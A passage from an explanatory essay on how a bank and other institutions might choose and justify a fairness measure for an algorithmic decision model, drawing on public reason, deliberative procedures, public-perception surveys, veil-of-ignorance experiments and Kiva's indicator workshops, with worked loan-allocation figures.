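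Legislators have the authority to bind people who disagree with them, and courts can protect people whom legislators neglect. Wong argues that anti-discrimination law is still not enough, because it covers familiar traits such as race and sex while a model can disadvantage people through patterns that no statute mentions, and because laws change slowly. Another problem is that enforcement can change quickly, as when several American agencies gave up disparate impact within a year. Courts usually act only after somebody has been harmed and has sued. Even a clear law normally forbids some rules and permits many others, so the bank still has to choose a rule and defend it.

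### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks what kind of defence should satisfy an applicant whom a bank refuses. If the bank's explanation only has to meet the bank's own standards, accountability becomes a formality. But if it has to meet the applicant's standards, anyone can veto even an accurate and careful system.

Binns's answer draws on public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that Rawls developed in his later work. Reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and much else, so rules that bind all of them need a justification that each could accept from some shared point of view. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists even if the Pope really did know God's will. The principles that Binns suggests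 everyone might share include equal basic freedoms, equal opportunities and fair shares of income and wealth.

Philosophers mostly apply public reason to laws, but some extend it to private power, and Binns applies it to the bank. The bank would have to explain where its data came from, how often it makes each kind of error, why it chose its cut-off and which moral standards it built into the model. It would have to defend all this with evidence and principles that any reasonable applicant could accept. Applicants have to meet the same standard. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and a new scoring system removes that advantage, those tenants have no public reason to demand it back.

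Binns considers the objection that democratic laws already serve this purpose. He replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that making a company explain its goals may reveal violations nobody had noticed.

Public reason is more useful for excluding bad justifications than for choosing between good ones. "We hold everyone to one standard" and "we give everyone who would repay the same chance" both appeal to ideas that most citizens share, so the bank could defend either a single cut-off or equal true positive rates. Binns deliberately leaves open what the shared principles are and expects citizens to work them out among themselves.

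### A procedure borrowed from health care

Wong wants the people affected to take part in that work. He appeals to the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say, directly or through representatives, in decisions that significantly affect them. Since they will still disagree, he borrows a procedure called accountability for reasonableness. Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed it for health planners, who can't pay for every treatment that patients reasonably want. Adapted to the bank, it has four conditions:

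- **Publicity.** The bank publishes its fairness measure and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language which groups gain and which lose.
- **Relevance.** The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Including a broad range of affected people is a way to test this.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the choice, and the bank reconsiders it when new evidence or arguments appear.
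- **Regulation.** A public body makes sure that the bank meets the other three conditions.

Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". Wong is sympathetic to an amendment by Badano, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. This shifts attention from the number of objections to their strength.

The amendment does not settle whose objections to compare. If the objectors are creditworthy applicants, considered by group, the highest refusal rate among the three ways of making 600 loans is 33.3% under a single cut-off (for group B), 27.3% under equal true positive rates (for both groups) and 33.3% under statistical parity (for group A), so equal true positive rates would be the best of the three. But if the objectors are individuals, the worst placed are the low scorers in A, who have no chance of a loan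 under any of the three rules. A lottery among all 1,200 applicants would give each of them a 50% chance, but borrowers would repay only about 300 of the 600 loans, compared with 480 under the single cut-off.

Wong doesn't think a poll can replace discussion. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues let people vote on which information a model may use, the voters never had to answer each other's reasons or hear from people the model would harm. But discussion is biased towards people who argue well, so Wong suggests making room for personal stories and other ways of speaking. He leaves open who should take part, including whether non-citizens should.

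The topic of a consultation matters as much as who is invited. Amsterdam's welfare recipients wanted the city to abandon its model, so a meeting about which fairness measure to use would not have addressed their main objection.

### When the majority gains

Discussion may have to end in a vote, and a majority can choose a rule that burdens a minority. Suppose the bank's applicants vote between a single cut-off and statistical parity, and each supports the rule that gives her the better chance of a loan. The 400 high scorers in A vote for the cut-off and the 400 low scorers in B vote for parity. The choice doesn't affect anyone else's chances, so the result is a tie.

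Suppose instead that 900 applicants come from A and 300 from B, the share of high scorers in each group is the same as before, and there is money for 700 loans. The cut-off wins by 600 votes to 200. Group B's complaint is as strong as before, but fewer people are making it. The problem is worse for detention, because most voters never expect to be defendants.

Badano's test and constitutional rights both offer some protection, since neither depends on how many people are on each side. But losing a vote doesn't prove a group has been wronged. If B were the larger group, the high scorers in A would lose the vote, and a supporter of equal treatment would say they were the ones who needed protection. Any safeguard for minorities therefore relies on a prior view of which burdens are unjust.

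### What the public prefers

Several researchers have tried to find out which definition ordinary people hold. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, a statistical model estimated which of four definitions best fitted each person's answers.

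| Definition that fitted the answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None with confidence | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and accuracy in the cancer one. Participants may have compared the predictions without checking them against the outcomes, which is easier. To test this, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a screen that calculated all four gaps. Statistical parity still fitted the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario, so the cancer result is less secure.

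In a separate question, participants chose between three algorithms. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of each. More people chose the first, which was the most accurate overall, when the stakes were high, as with cancer, than when they were low, as with flu. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people value accuracy above equality when the stakes are high. However, the third algorithm was less accurate than the first for both sexes, so some participants may only have been rejecting levelling down.

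Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) got a different answer by asking about individuals in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* Two people each want a $50,000 loan, but the lender has only $50,000. Participants learned how reliably each applicant repaid loans and rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 to 9: giving it all to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, a proportional division gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

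In the first study, 200 Americans generally rated proportional division fairest, though they saw no clear difference between that and giving everything to the better applicant when the applicants' rates were very far apart. In a second study, 1,800 other people also learned the applicants' race. Proportional division was still the favourite overall, but when the rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, participants rated giving everything to the better applicant above an equal split only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

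The two teams offered people different options, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest different rules for the bank. If the bank handed out its 600 loans by lottery, with chances proportional to scores, group A would get 360 loans and group B 240. This lottery is close to what Saxena's participants preferred, but it fails statistical parity by 20 percentage points.

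Both teams relied on paid online workers with nothing at stake, and both worked before chatbots made AI familiar to most people, so opinions may have changed since. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* also reports that people find algorithmic fairness more of a problem in some fields than in others, so a survey about loans may be a poor guide to bail. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes the more basic objection that using such surveys to choose a measure assumes people are good judges of what is fair, which the surveys themselves can't show. A bank can still use them to learn whether its customers will find a rule hard to accept.

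### Choosing behind a veil

Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows her own place in society and so nobody can favour herself. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried a version of this in five online studies with 2,508 people (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023).

Participants played a game in which four players harvested trees, each in a separate field, and earned more money for a bigger harvest. Some fields had many trees and others few. An AI assistant could either help the players in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Each participant chose which principle the assistant would follow. Some already knew which field they had, and the rest found out only after choosing.

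Most of those who didn't know their field chose to help the worst off. In the second study, with 890 people, the odds of making that choice were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If 30% of people who knew their field had chosen it, for example, about 53% would have done so behind the veil. The odds were 2.2 times as high in the third study, 4.5 times in the fourth and 9.3 times in the first, though the first was small and its estimate imprecise. In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues labelled the principles only "A" and "B" and showed their effects in charts, and the veil made no significant difference. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary for general readers, Gabriel and McKee (2023) say that people behind the veil preferred to help the worst off in all five studies, but they don't mention the fifth study's null result.

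The researchers then offered each participant another, hypothetical round in a new field. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices, and mentioning fairness predicted those choices better than attitude to risk did. But concern for other people can't be the whole explanation, because the veil still had an effect in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were computer programs.

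The experiments give an institution a good reason to settle its principles before anyone knows who will benefit, but they provide much weaker support for the principle that people chose. Participants had only two options, neither of which was an equal share or a guaranteed minimum, and earlier experiments had found support for combining a minimum with a high total. The veil also hid from participants only the number of trees in their own field, whereas Rawls's version, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, hides people's race, sex, wealth and abilities. The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that their study was "only a part of the puzzle" and that it left open how to run a fair and inclusive process.

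A veil of ignorance also leaves open which fairness measure the bank should use. Someone who knew neither her group nor her score would have a 50% chance of a loan under each of the three rules. Her chance of getting a loan and repaying it would be 40% with a single cut-off, 36% with equal true positive rates and 35% with statistical parity. The economist John Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to maximize the overall return, which favours the single cut-off. Rawls expected them to protect the worst position, but they would first have to agree on which position that was.

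### Designing measures at Kiva

Kiva, an American non-profit organization, lets members of the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world. An algorithm recommends borrowers to lenders and so affects who gets funded. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which nine employees from five departments worked out how Kiva could tell whether its recommendations were fair.

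Kiva employees raised issues that no standard fairness measure covers. One worried that a large, clear photograph of a smiling face would attract lenders for no good reason. Another suggested rotating borrowers through the best positions on the site, as a farmers' market moves its stalls. A third asked how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding which loans deserve attention instead of giving lenders good search tools.

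Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many visitors became lenders and how often loans got funded when they were about to expire or were nearly complete. No group found it easy to combine its indicators into an overall verdict, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant proposed giving each indicator a weight, trying out the weights and adjusting them.

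The workshops show that people without a technical role can help design measures. But the participants were employees speaking for borrowers and lenders, and no borrowers took part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues chose them because employees will decide what Kiva does next, which is practical but falls short of the all-affected principle. Employees argued that attracting lenders eventually helps borrowers by making more money available. A borrower whose loan was never funded might want a different indicator.

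### Keeping several measures

If no group can agree on a single measure, perhaps nobody should have to choose one. Dai and Xiao argue that organizations should keep conflicting measures, for three reasons. First, each measure expresses a moral position that some people hold, so dropping it leaves them out. Second, a concept like fairness, like Wittgenstein's example of a game, has no single feature common to every case, so any one formula captures only part of it. Third, training a model to do well on a single number often raises that number without improving the model in any useful sense, which is harder to do when the model must satisfy several measures at once.

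They recommend that organizations set a tolerance for each measure and publish a "Metric Provenance Sheet" explaining the measure's assumptions and whose values it reflects or omits. The sheet would be useful and easy to produce. But someone has to set the tolerances, which brings back the original problem of who should choose.

Suppose the bank limits the gaps between A and B in approval rates, true positive rates and the share of borrowers who repay. It has 600 loans and lends to the highest scorers in each group first. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, it can move 60 loans from A to B:

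| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56.7% | 43.3% | 13.3 |
| True positive rate | 75.6% | 71.7% | 3.9 |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80.0% | 66.2% | 13.8 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, there is no solution, because bringing the approval rates close enough requires moving at least 70 loans, while keeping the repayment rates close enough allows moving at most 40. One of the limits would then have to be relaxed, and choosing which one means ranking the measures after all.

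### One applicant

The bank also has to decide about particular people, and Dai and Xiao give no rule for that. For 800 of the 1,200 applicants, the chance of a loan depends on whether the bank uses the single cut-off, equal true positive rates or statistical parity. A low scorer in B, for example, has no chance under the cut-off but some chance under the other two rules.

Each of the three measures describes how a rule treats groups, so counting how many support a decision in her favour does not show how she should be treated. The builder should therefore decide on the rule and its tolerances, and give reasons for them, before scoring anyone. Adjusting results afterwards invites favouritism and, in the United States, the kind of lawsuit that New Haven lost.

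The builder can still use disagreement between the rules to see where better information would help most. The bank could ask every low scorer in both groups for rent records or other evidence of reliability. Some would turn out to be good risks, and the bank could lend to them under any of the three rules.

For the rest, the bank has to apply the rule it chose. If it moved 60 loans by lottery, a low scorer in B would have a 15% chance of getting one, assuming the law allowed the lottery to depend on her group. If she lost, the bank could truthfully tell her that the draw was fair. It would also owe an explanation to a low scorer in A who was left out of the draw despite being just as likely to repay.
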